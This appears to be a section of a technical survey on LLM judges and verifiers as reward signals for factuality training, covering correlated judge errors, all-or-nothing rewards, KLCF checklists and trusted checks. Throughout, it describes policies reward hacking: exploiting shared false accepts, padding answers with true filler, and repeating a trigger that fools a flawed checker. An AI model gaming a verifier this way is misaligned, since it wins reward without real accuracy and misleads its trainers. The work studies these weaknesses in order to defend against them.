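Using several judges seems an obvious way to cancel out the quirks of one. How well it works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* judges is ρ, then

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. A claim verifier makes the same decision. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

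The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the nine judges had made their mistakes independently, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of that gap. The judges' unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, and all nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their mistakes were independent. People also disagreed about many of these pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose.

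Newer models share even more of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs:

| Judges | Effective votes | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 2.77 | 66% | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and the five small ones | 3.83 | 78% | 91.5% |

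Adding the small models brought more independent votes, but the mixed panel was less accurate than the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did best. So a panel's accuracy still needs to be tested, however independent its votes are.

Errors that judges share do further harm in training. Suppose each of three judges accepts 10% of false claims, and a claim earns reward only if all three accept it. If their errors were independent, one false claim in a thousand would pass. But if half of each judge's false accepts are claims that all three accept, about 5% of false claims would pass. The panel removes the scattered errors, which training tolerates fairly well anyway, but leaves the shared ones, which the policy can learn to exploit.

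Repeated votes from one judge are even less dependable. When Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write out its reasoning and took the majority of five verdicts, the share of empty responses it wrongly accepted rose from 12.6% to 40.4%. The larger Qwen2.5-72B improved but still accepted 50.9%.

### One verdict for the whole answer

Another repair, used by Binary RAR and MARCH, turns the verdicts into a single pass-or-fail reward for the whole answer. The best argument for this is how GRPO handles small differences in reward.

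A pass-or-fail verdict removes small score differences, which the original GRPO can magnify because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose four answers are equally accurate, but a judge that scores from 0 to 1 gives three of them 0.70 and the fourth 0.72 because of its style. The fourth answer's advantage is 0.015 ÷ 0.0087, or 1.73, the same as for one passing answer in a group where the other three fail. A style bonus of 0.02 can therefore affect the policy as much as being the only correct answer.

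The experimental support for all-or-nothing rewards is weaker than it looks. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared an all-or-nothing reward with one that fell in proportion to the share of wrong numbers. Training with the all-or-nothing reward gave an average of 61.3% over seven tests, compared with 55.5% for the proportional one. But they also compared rewards of −1 and 0 with rewards of 0 and 1, which rank every answer identically, and the averages were 59.1% and 50.4%. If adding a constant can move the result by nearly nine points, details of the training setup may also explain some of the all-or-nothing reward's six-point advantage.

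The main objection is that a long answer with one slip earns nothing. The table assumes that each claim has an independent 90% chance of being right and that the policy writes eight answers per question:

| Claims per answer | Chance that an answer passes | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 12% | 35% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 89% |

When all eight answers fail, the policy learns nothing from the question. It gets no reward for cutting its errors from five to one. If the verifier wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, about a third of flawless answers with 20 claims would also fail.

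Pass-or-fail rewards suit short answers better than long ones. Baichuan-M3's weighted penalty avoids this problem by keeping partial credit, but it still allows varied filler.

### Rewards prepared before training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do the searching in advance. Their method, KLCF, has the base model answer each question eight times and checks the claims against a stored copy of Wikipedia. Supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become a checklist for that question. The supported and refuted claims together train a small *truthfulness model*, which scores new claims from 0 to 1 without seeing any evidence. In the best version for a 14-billion-parameter model, the reward is

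0.25 × recall + 0.25 × precision + 0.5 × truthfulness

with small extra terms for general quality, length and format. Recall is the share of the checklist that the answer states correctly. Precision is the share it gets right among the checklist facts it mentions, and truthfulness is the average score of all claims in the answer.

Each part corrects for a weakness in another. These results are from LongWiki, a test of long answers. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to the base model's on another test, LongFact:

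| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.66 | 0.44 | – |
| Checklist only | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.37 | 0.72 | 37% |
| Both | 0.68 | 0.55 | 95% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone made the model leave out much of what it knew, and the checklist prevented this.

The method also computes rewards faster, taking 127 seconds per training step compared with 1,056 for a FActScore reward. The time saved would make up for the 20 hours of preparation after about 78 steps, and several training runs can use the same checklists. Training involves no search, so the policy can no longer influence one through its wording.

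But filler can still raise the reward. Suppose an answer has twelve claims with an average truthfulness of 0.7. Adding ten true generalities that score 0.95 each would raise the average to 0.81 and the reward by 0.06. The generalities don't improve recall, and the length penalty counts against them, so the incentive to add them is weaker than when the reward is factual precision alone.

KLCF also ties the policy to what the base model already knew, because a fact that the base model never stated in its eight answers can't be on the checklist. A model that judges from memory scores what the checklist doesn't cover, so a false belief that Wikipedia didn't expose may earn full marks. Li, Wang and colleagues accept this limit because they want the model to state honestly what it has learned, not to learn new facts. The stored evidence also goes out of date, and the policy trains against a scorer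 that doesn't change. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model that scored reasoning steps and became less accurate as training went on because it was never updated.

### Limits on training and on sources

Some repairs limit how far the policy can exploit the verifier's errors but don't correct those errors. A KL penalty does this, though it needs tuning and also restrains real improvement. Early stopping also limits exploitation, but the training reward can keep rising after quality has peaked, so deciding when to stop requires a quality score separate from that reward.

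If the verifier's error rates are known, researchers can correct the reward for them. The expected reward is *a* + *J* × true reward, so subtracting *a* and dividing by *J* recovers the true reward on average. GRPO's averaging would cancel this correction, so researchers apply it after the averaging. According to Gupta and Joshi, one version failed on wrong answer keys that resembled the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates, and nobody has tested it against an exploitable false accept. It would probably fail there too, because the error rate rises as the policy learns to exploit the false accept.

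Mixing in a trusted check helps more. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed arithmetic checker with a perfect one. When they used the perfect checker at every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

People are the closest thing to a perfect checker of claims. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have a biography checked. At that price, checking a tenth of the roughly 16,000 answers in a run like that of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues would cost $6,400, and checking half would cost $32,000. These sums are small by the standards of model training, but an online run would have to wait for people to finish checking.

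Developers can also restrict the verifier to a list of approved sources. This keeps out many copied legends, but the verifier then rejects true claims that only smaller sites document. If a program can look up or calculate a fact, its result can replace the judge's verdict, as in the solver-based checks of company accounts and the database check of citations. Writing style can't affect the program's result, though a language model usually still decides which figure a sentence refers to.

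The table sets each weakness beside the repairs for it and the gap that remains.

| Weakness | Repair | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts empty or formulaic text | Train it on known tricks, or use a classifier | New tricks still pass, and the tests used reference answers |
| The judge checks only part of a claim | Give full credit only when it finds all the evidence | Needs annotated evidence and a fixed collection |
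| The judge reasons without consulting the source | Require quotations | A real quotation may be false or beside the point |
| The answer sways the judge | Hide the answer from the checker | Covers only numbers and can miss false premises |
| One judge has quirks | Use several judges | Judges share many errors, which the policy can exploit |
| Partial credit rewards style and filler | Pass or fail the whole answer | Long answers rarely pass, and short ones pass easily |
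| Live search is slow and follows the claim's wording | Prepare a checklist and a truthfulness model | Limited by the base model's knowledge |
| The policy drifts towards exploits | KL penalty, early stopping or some trusted checks | Needs tuning, an outside score or costly labels |
| Sources are weak or copy one another | Approved source lists | Rejects true claims that the list doesn't cover |
| Figures or citations are wrong | Look them up or calculate them | May check the wrong figure or accept an irrelevant paper |
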